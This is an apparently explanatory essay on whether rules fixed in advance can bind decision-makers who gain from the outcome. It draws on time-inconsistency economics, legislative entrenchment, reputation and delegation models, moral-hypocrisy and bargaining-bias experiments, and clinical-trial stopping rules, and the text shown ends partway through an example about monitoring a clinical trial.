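# Can procedures fixed in advance bind decision-makers who gain from the outcome?

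## When a decision-maker sets rules for itself

A pre-commitment is a rule or procedure that a person or organisation adopts to limit its own later choices. For example, a company might announce that it will delay a new product if the product fails a safety test. When the results arrive months later, only the managers who made the promise have the authority to decide whether the product failed. The score is close to the pass mark, their bonuses depend on the launch date, and a competitor is about to release something similar.

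These managers are interested decision-makers, meaning that they apply a rule and gain or lose by the result. Governments are in the same position when they apply deficit limits to their own budgets, and so are researchers who test their own drugs and AI developers who judge whether their own models are safe to release. Economists, lawyers and political scientists disagree about how much a rule can achieve when the people it binds also apply it.

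### Why a sincere promise can fail

The managers need not have been lying from the start. A plan that is best to announce today may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out, which economists call time inconsistency. Much of the later work on this problem starts from Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). The government in their account has no private interests, everybody agrees on what it should aim for, and it knows what its actions will do. It still gets worse results by choosing the best action at each moment than it could get by following a rule, because people decide what to do today partly by guessing what the government will do later.

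Kydland and Prescott's simplest example is a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built there, but once houses exist, it is best to protect them with expensive dams and levees. The government can announce that it will never build the dams, but people can foresee that it will change its mind once the houses are there. Unless a law forbids building, they will build the houses and the government will then build the dams. The same problem arises with patents. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everybody copy it, but a government that regularly did so would see fewer inventions.

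The algebra is short. Let S be welfare, let π₁ and π₂ be the government's actions in two periods, and let x₁ and x₂ be what the public does in each. Since people look ahead, x₁ depends on π₂ as well as on π₁. A government that waits until the second period chooses π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

This counts the direct effect of the action and its effect on what people do next. A government that could fix π₂ at the beginning would use a longer condition:

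∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The additional term is the value of whatever people did in the first period because they expected π₂. By the second period, x₁ has already happened, so the term drops out. For the company, x₁ is how customers, regulators and job applicants responded to the promise. Once they have placed their orders, dropped their demands for regulation or joined the staff, a delay produces no more of that response but still costs the company as much as before.

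Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation, and most of the later argument about delegation uses it too. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. A government that decides afresh in each period is therefore tempted to create slightly more inflation than the public expects. The public anticipates this, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no less unemployment.

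This can happen even when policymakers are not "stupid or evil", as Kydland and Prescott put it, or even short-sighted. Their policymaker weighs the whole future at every step, but nothing makes him count the effect that expectations about his decision had on people earlier. The managers in the example are in a worse position because they have this problem and also a private stake.

The usual illustration of pre-commitment is Homer's story of Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens without wrecking his ship. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore whatever he orders later. The social theorist Jon Elster made the story the central example of a theory of self-binding, which Sánchez-Cuenca (1997) drew on in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, a study of political rules. Sánchez-Cuenca describes a commitment as either removing an option or attaching a cost to it. Ulysses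 removed an option, while a dieter who authorises his boss to cut his wages by 5 per cent for every kilo he gains in a month attaches a cost.

Elster came to doubt that the story of Ulysses carries over to constitutions. In a 1989 remark that Sánchez-Cuenca cites, he said that the rope and the crew are outside Ulysses's control, whereas nothing is external to a polity. Sánchez-Cuenca gives the example of Article 79 of the German Basic Law, which bars amendments to certain other articles. He argues that the legislature could amend Article 79 first, and that in any case a constitution becomes void if enough people decide that it is.

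Many rules that look like self-binding actually bind somebody else. Sánchez-Cuenca imagines a religious government that writes Sunday closing for shops into the constitution, and another government that writes in a ban on subsidies to state-owned firms. Both rules are hard to change, but only the subsidy ban restricts the government that made it, because the Sunday rule applies to shopkeepers.

The timing of a self-imposed rule also matters. Ulysses gave his orders before he heard the Sirens. As Sánchez-Cuenca reports, the political scientist Adam Przeworski objects that real governments are usually already under pressure when they make their rules, and that the pressure that would have produced a bad decision then produces a bad rule. A government in the middle of a violent dispute with miners may credibly commit itself to years of further subsidies. Elster replied that many promises are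 broken without any such pressure, since even a politician who cares only about the general welfare can have reason to go back on his word, which is Kydland and Prescott's point. Past experience of temptation can even help. Sánchez-Cuenca retells North and Weingast's account of seventeenth-century England, in which a king who knows from earlier wars that he will seize money in the next one gives up the power to do so during peacetime. By the same reasoning, a company's promise is worth more if its managers make it before they have a product and a revenue forecast than if they make it in the month before launch.

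### Five points at which the promise can fail

Between the company's promise and an actual delay lie five steps, and the managers can defeat the promise at any of them.

Suppose a company's managers promise to delay a product's launch if it fails a safety test. The trigger is the condition that starts the procedure. "Fails the safety test" doesn't specify which test, which version of the product or what score, and the promise may not cover the version the managers are about to sell. The finding of fact is the judgement whether the condition holds. If the pass mark is 70 and the product scores 69, somebody has to decide whether to discard an odd reading, as a technician wants. The decision is separate, because the managers can accept that the product failed and launch it anyway, or never hold the meeting at which they would have to order the delay. Enforcement is whatever happens to them or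 the product if they launch. The managers can also amend the rule instead of breaking it, for example by lowering the pass mark to 65 a week before the test.

A remedy for one of these failures often does nothing for the others. A court that fines companies for selling failed products does not stop managers from recording a failure as a pass. Having an independent laboratory determine the test results prevents that, but managers can still change the pass mark.

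*Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) describes ways a legislature could evade an entrenched rule without changing its text. Suppose a legislature bans bicycles from the park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal the ban. A later legislature with only a simple majority in favour of cycling could avoid triggering the ban by declaring that two-wheelers made after 1900 are not bicycles, or by closing the park and reopening it as a "recreational area". It could also weaken enforcement by fining police officers $1,000 for each ticket they give a cyclist, or by giving every ticketed cyclist 10 per cent off his property tax. Posner and Vermeule are not very troubled by this, because courts regularly decide whether a disguised transaction is really the forbidden one. Their confidence is reasonable where an outsider interprets the rule, but in the company the managers interpret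 the promise themselves.

The power to amend rules raises the question of whether a legislature can bind its successors. Under American constitutional law, it cannot. One argument for that position is logical. If a legislature passes a ban and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal it, a simple majority could first repeal the two-thirds requirement and then repeal the ban. A further clause protecting the requirement could be repealed in the same way. Posner and Vermeule answer that the clause need only refer to itself. If it requires a two-thirds majority to repeal either the ban or the clause itself, a simple majority can repeal neither.

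Posner and Vermeule also argue that the law should drop its objection to entrenchment, because a government that can bind its successors can do useful things. Lenders may charge it less interest, for instance, if a later government needs a supermajority to repudiate the debt. The Supreme Court took the opposite view when it held invalid Ohio's attempt to make the town of Canfield a permanent county seat, through a statute that declared it "permanently established". Posner and Vermeule say a later legislature that ignored a valid entrenchment would be acting illegally, whether or not any court was willing to stop it.

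An ordinary company policy has no clause that makes it hard to change, so the board can amend it by the same vote that adopted it. Adding such a clause runs into a difficulty that Sánchez-Cuenca describes in legislatures, where the conditions that make a rule hard to repeal usually make it hard to pass. He sees two ways around this. Constitutions can sometimes be adopted by a simple majority but changed only by a much larger one. A crisis can also briefly produce more agreement than normal politics will produce again, so a rule passed then is safe from repeal afterwards. An accident or scandal might give a company a similar opportunity.

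### When reputation is enough

Suppose no court will enforce the company's promise and nobody outside the company can stop the launch. The managers still have a reason to keep their word, because people who see the company break one promise will trust it less afterwards. A simple model shows how strong that reason can be.

Let b be the one-time gain from breaking the rule. Outsiders notice the breach with probability q. If they do, the company loses trust worth v in every later period. The company values the next period at a fraction d of the present one, the period after that at d², and so on, so the lost trust is worth

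d·v + d²·v + d³·v + … = d·v/(1−d)

at the moment of decision. Since outsiders notice only with probability q, the expected loss is q times this sum, and the rule holds if

b ≤ q·d·v/(1−d).

If v is 1, b is the number of periods of trust that the breach is worth. At d = 0.95, d/(1−d) is 19.

| Gain from the breach (b) | Chance that outsiders notice (q) | Weight on the next period (d) | Largest gain that reputation can outweigh | Does the rule hold? |
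|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 9.5 | No |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 15.2 | Yes |
| 30 | 1 | 0.95 | 19 | No |
| 10 | 1 | 0.8 | 4 | No |

With a gain of 10, the company follows the rule only once the chance of detection, q, passes about 53 per cent. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be simple and easy to understand, so that a departure would be obvious to everyone. In this model, that raises q. But with a gain of 30, the company benefits from breaking the rule even if detection is certain.

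Reputation therefore constrains a company least when the stakes are highest. The left-hand side of the condition is the gain from one particular launch. The right-hand side is the largest gain that reputation can outweigh, and it depends on what trust is worth in ordinary later periods. That limit would rise too if trust became more valuable in proportion to the launch, but an exceptional launch is by definition worth more than the company's usual business.

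High stakes also tend to reduce d. Managers who think the company may not survive, or that whoever launches first will own the market, have little reason to care about its reputation in ten years. If a company weights the next period at 0.95 and then comes to believe it has a 16 per cent chance of failing in each period, it behaves as if d were about 0.8, and its ceiling falls from 19 to 4. Likewise, the king who seizes money in wartime has the same reputation to lose as in peacetime but much less use for it.

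The model assumes that nobody ever forgives a breach. If customers forget after five periods, the ceiling at d = 0.95 and q = 1 is about 4.3 instead of 19. The model also treats the company as one person, although the managers may collect the gain as this year's bonus and leave the loss of trust to their successors. It assumes that outsiders agree on what counts as a breach and respond together. One account of why powerful people obey rules at all depends on that coordination, and OpenAI's board tested that account in November 2023. Some outsiders, especially shareholders, may welcome the breach. The managers in the model also know when they are cheating, while people who judge their own case often persuade themselves that they are being fair. Amending the rule openly may reduce trust much less than breaching it, or not at all, if the managers give a plausible reason.

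### Penalties, automatic rules and delegation

If the loss of trust is too small, the company can add to it. Let the managers agree to a fine f, payable whenever outsiders notice a breach. The condition becomes

b ≤ q·[f + d·v/(1−d)].

For a gain of 30, detection at 0.8 and d at 0.95, a fine of 18.5 is just enough. A bonus can replace f if the managers receive it some years later, on condition that no breach has come to light. Somebody has to collect the fine or withhold the bonus, and it helps if that person gains by doing so. Sánchez-Cuenca's dieter chose a good enforcer in his boss, who saves money with every kilo. A fine that the managers' own subordinates would have to impose adds very little deterrence.

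Another approach is to remove the later decision. Hernán Cortés sank his ships in Mexico so that neither he nor his men could retreat. A company could set its shipping software to block every order until the test system records a pass. This would stop managers who accept that the product failed and still want to launch it, but not managers who record a pass for a failed product or a manager who has the password to override the block.

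Delegation gives the decision to someone who does not share the rule-maker's interest. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, argued that society can benefit from appointing a central banker who cares more about stable inflation, relative to employment, than society does. The public knows that such a person has little desire to create surprise inflation, so it expects lower inflation. Similarly, the company could give the launch decision to a safety officer who cares more about failures than the shareholders do, and whose pay does not depend on sales.

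Most delegation has nothing to do with commitment. People hire lawyers, for example, because lawyers know the law. Sánchez-Cuenca argues that delegation binds only if the agent has different preferences or incentives and enough independence to act on them. If the managers can give the safety officer orders, the temptation to launch will lead them to order a launch. But an independent officer can also use that independence against the company. Sánchez-Cuenca therefore expects workable arrangements to combine some autonomy with some control, and his example is American trade policy. After the tariff act of 1930 turned out badly, Congress handed tariff negotiations to the president in 1934. It let him lower tariffs by no more than half and required him to get his authority renewed after three years. This gave the president some freedom to make agreements that Congress could not have made, because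 every member was protecting a local industry, while Congress kept the power to end the arrangement.

### Who can undo the delegation?

That last power is the weak point. McCallum argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) that a contract between a government and its central bank does not remove the motive for time inconsistency but merely relocates it. A decision-maker that could not keep its original promise now has to keep a promise not to interfere with its agent. A government that has promised to penalise its central bank for inflating can decline to impose the penalty if it wants surprise inflation, and the company's managers can likewise dismiss the safety officer.

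McCallum also argued that it is wrong to presume a central bank without a commitment device must give in to the temptation to inflate. The bank can see what giving in would lead to and refrain. If he is right, some decision-makers with a stake in the outcome will keep their rules without such a device, although outsiders would have trouble identifying them beforehand.

*Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* (Jensen, 1997) formalizes the objection about relocation and finds that delegation does not overcome the credibility problem if the government delegates at its own discretion and without cost. Making the central banker costly to replace improves the outcome where policy already fell short of the best, but it also makes the best policy less credible. The reputation condition suggests a reason. The value of trust, v, is how much better off the government is with trust than without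 it. Delegation that is costly to undo improves the outcome without trust, so the government loses less if trust breaks down.

Defenders of delegation reply that governments can seldom undo it easily. Giordani and Spagnolo (2001) argue in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence* that political institutions can make renegotiating a delegation slower, less rewarding for the government, or impossible. They regard the European Central Bank as a credible delegation for this reason. Rotondi (2000) asks in the subtitle of *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* whether the costs of reappointment really need to be prohibitive.

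In *Deus ex machina*, Bilbiie (2006) raises an objection that applies at an earlier stage than McCallum's. In his model, the government writes its central bank a contract that penalizes each additional unit of inflation, and the right penalty would produce the policy that the government could never deliver itself. But the government still has its ordinary incentives when it drafts the contract, so it picks a penalty that leaves policy where its own period-by-period choices would have left it. It never signs the better contract, so it has no need to undo it later. Bilbiie finds that aversion to changing the contract only postpones the problem, unless that aversion is infinite.

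Bilbiie's result assumes that the government has no more power to commit itself at the drafting stage than it had before. The same assumption would rule out commitment in the cases of King and Parliament in the seventeenth century and of a company that makes its promise before it has anything to sell. He and McCallum do establish that delegation does not create binding force by itself. It adds no protection if the person who can undo it faces the same gain, at the same moment and with as little exposure.

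How a rule can be undone therefore affects whether it binds, as the reputation condition shows. Suppose again that the gain from an early launch is 30, too large for reputation to outweigh even if detection is certain. Now suppose the managers need two periods to remove the safety officer, and the advantage of being early shrinks by a quarter in each. By the time they can launch, the gain has fallen to about 16.9, below the ceiling of 19. If the removal must also be public, q is 1 and the full ceiling applies. If it requires a shareholder vote or a severance payment, that expense further reduces the gain. Kydland and Prescott suggested something similar in 1977, that Congress might legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that would take effect only after a two-year delay. Delay works best against gains that fade, and does little to stop managers who would profit from a weaker safety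 test every year, since they can start the two-year process now and wait.

### Binding oneself too tightly

A rule can itself be wrong, although the discussion so far has assumed that it is correct and that the danger lies in breaking it. The company may discover that its test measures the wrong thing, and that the product that failed is safer than the one already on sale. Perfect enforcement of the promise would then keep the more dangerous product on the shelves.

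Law (2005), in *The Paradox of Omnipotence*, calls the two dangers undercommitment and overcommitment, and argues that a government that overcomes the first must then face the second. He adds that constitutions can make commitment problems worse by entrenching powers and immunities that a government cannot give away. For instance, a government that cannot waive its immunity from lawsuits cannot offer a lender the right to sue. Law thinks courts are well placed to adjust how tightly a government's promises bind it. When they do so, they risk their reputation for fair and effective judgments, which is the source of their power.

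The same drawback appears in the delegation models. Rogoff's central banker keeps inflation down but does too little for employment when a large supply shock hits, so Rogoff concludes that the ideal central banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. Similarly, a safety officer who never approved anything would solve the company's commitment problem but put it out of business. Sánchez-Cuenca notes that Cortés, too, would have been safer with a ship or two left if his campaign had gone badly. Researchers have begun to raise the issue for software that can bind itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists rigid and mistaken commitments among the risks of AI systems dealing with one another, and limits on the power to commit among the possible remedies.

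The common remedy is an escape clause, a written exception that lets the bound party depart from the rule without breaking it. Kydland and Prescott briefly proposed one when they wrote that policy rules should be slow to change except in emergencies. Somebody then has to decide what counts as an emergency. If the managers decide, the clause brings back the problem the rule was meant to solve, because managers who merely want to launch will say the test is flawed, often with as much conviction as managers who have found a real flaw.

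Charging managers for using an escape clause can, up to a point, deter ordinary departures from a rule while still allowing justified ones. Suppose that breaking the rule for ordinary commercial reasons is worth 10 to the managers, and that in the rare case where the rule is badly wrong, they would lose 100 by keeping it. A charge of 40 stops the ordinary departures and permits the rare one. This works only if the managers themselves bear the loss from a wrong rule and no launch is worth more than 40 to them for private reasons. If a launch is worth more than that, they will pay the charge and claim an emergency.

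Legislatures sometimes set an expiry date instead. Posner and Vermeule point out that an ordinary statute, which lasts until somebody repeals it, is already a compromise between stability and flexibility, and that Congress adds a sunset provision when it wants more flexibility than usual. A company could let its promise lapse after two years unless the board renews it. Nobody would then have to prove that the test was flawed to get rid of it, but managers with a product to sell would know how long to wait for the promise to lapse.

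## Experiments: people who apply a fair procedure to their own case

In the reputation model, managers know when they are breaking a rule. Laboratory experiments can test that assumption because the experimenter controls what participants stand to gain and when they learn it.

### A coin tossed in private

*In a Very Different Voice* (C. Daniel Batson and colleagues, 1997) reports three small studies in which 80 female undergraduates faced the same dilemma. Each student had to assign a pleasant task and a dull task, one to herself and the other to a fellow participant. In the first study, the experimenters did not mention morality, and 16 of 20 students gave themselves the pleasant task.

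In another of the studies, students could toss a coin in private before deciding. Ten of 20 did so, and nine of those ten took the pleasant task. If all ten had obeyed a fair coin, the probability of nine or more such results would have been

[C(10,9) + C(10,10)] / 2¹⁰ = 11/1024 ≈ 0.011,

or about 1 in 93. Honest luck is therefore a poor explanation. About five of the ten should have won the toss, which suggests that some four of the five who lost took the pleasant task anyway.

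That second estimate is very rough. With only ten tossers, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share who end up with the pleasant task runs from about 56 per cent to almost 100. At the lower end, only about one in nine of those who lost the toss would have ignored the result. The study is much better evidence that some people cheat than of how many do. Still, the coin did not visibly help the other participant. Ninety per cent of tossers took the pleasant task, compared with 80 per cent of the students in the first study, who had no coin.

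Nobody could have identified the cheats, because each of the nine could say she had won the toss. In the reputation model's terms, the chance of detection, q, was close to zero for any one student, and the pattern appeared only when the experimenters pooled the results. A company that settled its launches by private coin toss would have a 1 in 32 chance of winning five fair tosses in a row. An outsider would need a record of at least five launches to become suspicious, and a company may face only one or two that matter.

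People can cheat while appearing fair by tossing a coin first and deciding afterwards what heads meant. In *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999), Batson and his colleagues prevented this by labelling the coin so that participants could not misread the result, but the assignments were still unfair. Of the five points at which a promise can fail, this failure occurred at the decision, because the participants had a clear trigger and a clear finding of fact, and some disregarded both.

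A mirror worked better than the label. In the second study of 1999, the experimenters had participants face one to make them self-aware, on the theory that people would then compare their behaviour with their standards. Those who tossed the coin assigned the tasks fairly. In the third study, however, this depended on whether participants had moral standards in mind before they acted. When they did not, self-awareness led them to adjust their standards to fit their behaviour, and they acted less morally than before. By analogy, managers who reflect carefully on a launch may do so honestly if they have the pass mark in front of them, but may persuade themselves that the launch was acceptable if they have no such standard in mind.

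### Do people know that they are cheating?

Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002) tested other explanations for these results. One was that participants falsified the toss because the experiment did not make social standards prominent enough. Participants who tossed the coin and then took the pleasant task also rated their conduct as relatively moral, and another explanation was that the high ratings came from those who had honestly won. The data supported neither explanation. Tossing the coin seems to have made people feel fairer even when they ignored the result.

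Batson thinks people partly deceive themselves. Lönnqvist and colleagues, in *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?*, disagree. Their three studies, with 256 participants, used a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another. Participants were willing to let an apparently fair coin determine the payoffs only if they could fudge the result. People who sincerely believed in their own fairness would have had no reason to insist on being able to fudge it. The hypocrites also tended to value conformity, which fits a wish to look moral to other people.

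Evidence from a different kind of task points the other way. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010) compared what participants with a conflict of interest said in public with what they said in private. The two judgements were consistent, which suggests that participants believed their own biased assessments. This matters for professionals with two roles. A lawyer may exaggerate a client's chances to extract concessions from the other side, and then has to advise the client on whether to accept an offer. A lawyer who has come to believe the exaggeration will give the client bad advice.

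Both findings can be right, because people can make an honest mistake about the strength of a legal case much more easily than about whether a coin landed on heads. Most triggers in real procedures are more like the legal case. The company's managers, for example, had to decide whether to discard an odd reading from a safety test.

The remedy depends on which account is correct. A manager who knows that he is recording a failure as a pass can weigh the risk of getting caught, so a larger fine may deter him. It is much less likely to deter a manager who sincerely thinks the odd reading was a mistake, because he does not expect to pay it. Having someone else decide whether the reading was a mistake would be more useful in his case.

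### Learning one's side before or after reading the file

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) studied this sincere kind of bias with an experiment based on a real Texas lawsuit. David Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe the design. A motorcyclist is suing a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. Two participants, one for each side, read the same 27 pages of testimony from the case, and each knows the other has read them. A Texas judge has already read the same material and decided on an award, which the participants do not know. Each participant estimates the award, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000 of it, and says what settlement a neutral third party would consider fair.

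The pair then has 30 minutes to settle, using real money at a rate of $1 for every $10,000 in the case. The defendant starts with $10. Both sides submit bids every five minutes. If the bids overlap, the case settles at the midpoint. If not, each side pays $5,000 in legal fees. If the pair never settles, the plaintiff receives the judge's award of $30,560, and each side will have paid $25,000 in fees. That leaves the plaintiff with about $0.56 and the defendant with $4.44, because fees take half of the $10. Had they settled immediately at the judge's figure, the plaintiff would have had $3.06 and the defendant $6.94.

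Babcock and Loewenstein varied when participants learned their side. Some pairs learned it before they read the file. Others learned it only after they had read the file, estimated the award and judged what was fair. About 28 per cent of the pairs who learned their side first failed to settle, compared with about 6 per cent of those who learned it afterwards.

All the pairs knew their sides by the time they bargained, and they had the same money at stake. The difference came from how they had interpreted the file beforehand. According to Autor, the design rests on the hypothesis that people find it easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate once they have made it. Earlier experiments had shown that people with more biased estimates settled less often, but stubbornness might have caused both the bias and the failure to settle. Randomly assigning when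 people learned their sides rules out that explanation. Autor also notes that the timing no longer seems to matter once the analysis controls for the gap between the two sides' perceptions, as one would expect if the timing worked by changing those perceptions.

A little algebra shows how biased estimates can block a deal. Let P be the plaintiff's estimate of the award, D the defendant's, and c the fees that each side will pay if they fail to settle. The plaintiff gains from any settlement above P − c, and the defendant gains from any settlement below D + c. Both can gain only if

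P − D ≤ 2c.

With c at $25,000, they should be able to settle unless their estimates differ by more than $50,000. But in a later experiment with the same case, the estimates of pairs who failed to settle differed by only $41,800 on average. A pair that far apart could have gained from an early deal. One possible reason they failed is that a settlement saves only the fees not yet paid, and these shrink with every round. Another is that people turn down profitable offers they consider unfair. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, had already found that negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome were biased towards their own side, and that pairs with larger biases had longer strikes. The negotiators also remembered more of the facts that favoured them.

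Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) partly replicated the timing result in a computer laboratory. Participants who learned their side before reading the file again settled less often, but the effect was substantially smaller than in 1995, so the original gap of 22 percentage points is probably an overestimate.

### How two fair rules become one convenient rule

People can be biased in choosing a rule as well as in reading evidence. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment by Messick and Sentis in which participants were told that one person had received $25 for seven hours of work and were asked what another should get for ten. Participants who imagined themselves as the ten-hour worker said $35.24 on average, and those who imagined themselves as the seven-hour worker said $30.29.

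Equal hourly pay would give the ten-hour worker $35.71, and equal total pay would give him $25. The people who had worked longer gave answers very close to the hourly rule, while those who had worked less gave answers about halfway between the two. Because both rules are defensible, people could reach a convenient answer without rejecting fairness. A company that promises to delay an "unsafe" product leaves its managers a similar choice, since they can compare the product with a fixed standard or with whatever competitors are already selling.

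The same bias affects simpler findings of fact. In a 1954 study that *Creating Convergence* also describes, Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a rough football game between their universities and counted the infractions. Each group counted more infractions by the opposing team than that team's own supporters did.

### Warnings fail, but a written list helps

Telling people about the bias does not seem to reduce it. Babcock and colleagues report that informing participants about it changed neither the size of the bias nor the rate of settlement. Participants expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

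A small writing exercise did much better. In *Creating Convergence*, 98 MBA students bargained over the motorcycle case for points towards their grade in a negotiation class. Everyone learned their side before reading the file. Half then had to list the weaknesses in their own case before estimating the award.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
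| Average gap between the two sides' estimates | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average number of rounds to settle | 4.08 | 2.39 |

Nine pairs failed without the list and one failed with it. These numbers are small, and participants had read in the instructions that disputants often overrate their cases, so some may have changed their estimates to please the experimenters. That is less likely because plain warnings, which contain much the same hint, did not work. On this evidence, a company would do better to make its managers write out the case against launching before they interpret a test result than to send them on a course about bias.

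### From students to organisations

These experiments show that people bend fair procedures for small gains, even with no superior pressing them and no career at risk, but they cannot show how often a board or a company would do so. Larger gains increase the temptation, but they also bring scrutiny from lawyers, auditors and journalists. Colleagues may correct one another or, if they all have the same bonus at stake, reassure one another that an odd reading was a mistake. The participants also had no future relationship to protect, so they had less reason to worry about their reputation than a firm with regular customers would.

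Some evidence comes from people who bargain on behalf of organisations. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which often argue about pay by pointing to comparable school districts. The researchers asked each side which districts it considered comparable. The answers showed a self-serving bias, which was related to impasses in negotiations. As Autor points out, this was a survey, not an experiment. The representatives may have answered strategically, or some other feature of a district may have caused both the disagreement and the strikes. Still, the study suggests that experience and serious stakes do not remove the bias.

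Babcock and colleagues explain why people might learn so little from experience. To learn, a disputant would have to go to trial repeatedly and keep getting less than he expected, and even then he might decide the judges were unfair. Managers who interpret their own safety tests have even less chance to learn, because no judge tells them what the right answer was.

The managers also have no opponent. In the motorcycle case, two biased people disagreed, which cost them both money. When the managers alone decide whether the product passed, the same bias leads them to agree quickly and amicably that it did. The experiments therefore measure a form of bias that is unusually easy to see, because it leads to a dispute.

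The timing result supports fixing a procedure before anyone knows whom it will favour. Delaware applies the same idea when it requires a controlling shareholder to bind itself before bargaining starts. But the result applies only partly to a company that writes its own rules. Half of the participants in the 1995 experiment read the file without knowing whether they would be plaintiff or defendant, whereas a company always knows that it will be the seller. The company may not yet know which product will fall near the pass mark, or whether a strict reading of the test will hurt it or a competitor.

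The participants who read the file first had also applied their sense of fairness to the facts, which goes further than agreeing on a rule. A company that only adopts a pass mark of 70 leaves its managers to interpret a score of 69 after they know what the delay will cost. The company could get closer to the experiment by working through invented test results in advance, including one with an odd reading, and recording which count as failures.

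## Clinical trials: outcomes and stopping rules fixed in advance

Drug companies test their own products under rules they write before the results arrive. The company that starts and is responsible for a clinical trial, called the sponsor, has usually spent years developing the drug and stands to lose that investment if the trial fails. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the drug and which get a placebo or an existing treatment, so the sponsor cannot improve the result by giving the drug to healthier patients. The sponsor could still make the drug look better by choosing which outcomes to report and when to stop the trial.

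A trial may measure many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and hospital visits. If researchers test a useless drug on 12 independent outcomes, each at the usual 5 per cent level, the probability of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46. The probability of at least one that favours the drug is about 0.26. Outcomes in a real trial overlap, which lowers both figures, but a sponsor that picks its main outcome afterwards still has many chances to find a favourable one. A sponsor that sees results during the trial can also stop it when they look favourable.

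Three devices limit these choices. A dated entry in a public register records what the trial will measure. A stopping rule, written before the data arrive, sets how strong the early results must be to end the trial. While the trial is running, an independent committee sees the results and the sponsor does not. All three help even when the sponsor is honest, because people with a stake in the outcome tend to read ambiguous evidence in their own favour.

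### How repeated looks produce false results

Researchers usually call a difference between two treatments significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. They express the difference as a z-score, the number of standard errors it is from zero. A z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

That 5 per cent applies to a single test. Suppose researchers test the results after each fifth of the patients and stop as soon as z passes 1.96. The false-positive rate is then about 14 per cent, according to the University of Washington's lecture slides *Interim Monitoring* (2023). It would be about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵) if the five tests were independent, but each test includes all the patients from the earlier ones, so a fluke at one look tends to persist at the next. The z-scores at look i and a later look j have a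 correlation of √(i/j), or about 0.89 between the fourth look and the fifth. Ten looks raise the false-positive rate to 19 per cent and 20 looks to 25 per cent. With no limit on the number of looks, a useless drug is certain to pass eventually.

Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial in which both treatments worked equally well. After 143 patients in each group, 45 had recovered in one and 29 in the other, a significant difference (p = 0.042). The difference had not been significant at 142 patients per group. By the end of the trial the gap was still 16 patients, but each group was about two and a half times as large and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.212). A sponsor free to stop at 143 patients per group could have reported that one treatment was better.

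Clinical trials without a stopping rule used to be common. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) reports a survey of cancer trials in which 33 of 40 investigators had analysed their results while the trial was in progress. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

### Demanding more evidence early

Pocock proposed fixing the number of looks at the data in advance and using the same raised threshold for stopping at each one. With five looks, the trial stops early only if z reaches 2.413. In 1979, O'Brien and Fleming proposed a different rule, with a threshold that starts very high and falls as results from more patients come in.

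To see how it works, let X₁ to X₅ be the differences in each successive fifth of the patients, scaled so that each has a variance of 1. The z-score at look i is then

Zᵢ = (X₁ + … + Xᵢ)/√i.

O'Brien and Fleming stop the trial when the sum in the numerator reaches a fixed height a in either direction, which means when

|Zᵢ| ≥ a/√i.

For five looks, setting a at 4.562 brings the overall false-positive rate back to 5 per cent. The sum must reach the same threshold at every look, so the average difference per patient must be five times as large at the first look as at the last.

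| Look | Required z, no adjustment | Required z, Pocock | Required z, O'Brien–Fleming | Chance of reaching the O'Brien–Fleming value at this look if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.413 | 4.562 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.413 | 3.226 | 1 in 800 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 2.413 | 2.634 | 1 in 120 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 2.413 | 2.281 | 1 in 44 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 2.413 | 2.040 | 1 in 24 |
| Overall false-positive rate | 14% | 5% | 5% | |

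If the trial runs to the end, the O'Brien–Fleming rule makes success only slightly harder for the sponsor, because the final threshold is 2.040 instead of 1.96. Pocock's final threshold of 2.413 is harder to reach, so trials that use his rule need more patients. According to the University of Washington slides, Pocock himself recommends against using it.

One of Pocock's examples shows why researchers have to choose between such rules beforehand. He took a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma and supposed that its organisers had planned five looks at the data. At the last look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other, which gives a z-statistic of about 2.06. That result fails Pocock's rule but narrowly passes O'Brien and Fleming's, so anyone who chose the rule after seeing the data could have got either answer.

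### A committee that sees what the sponsor cannot

Someone has to be able to see a trial's results before it ends because patients might suffer in the meantime, although waiting until the end would avoid the whole problem. One trial tested whether the drug AZT, compared with a placebo, stopped mothers from passing HIV to their babies. Researchers planned to enrol 636 mother-baby pairs. After 363 births, 13 babies in the AZT group and 40 in the placebo group had HIV (z = 4.03).

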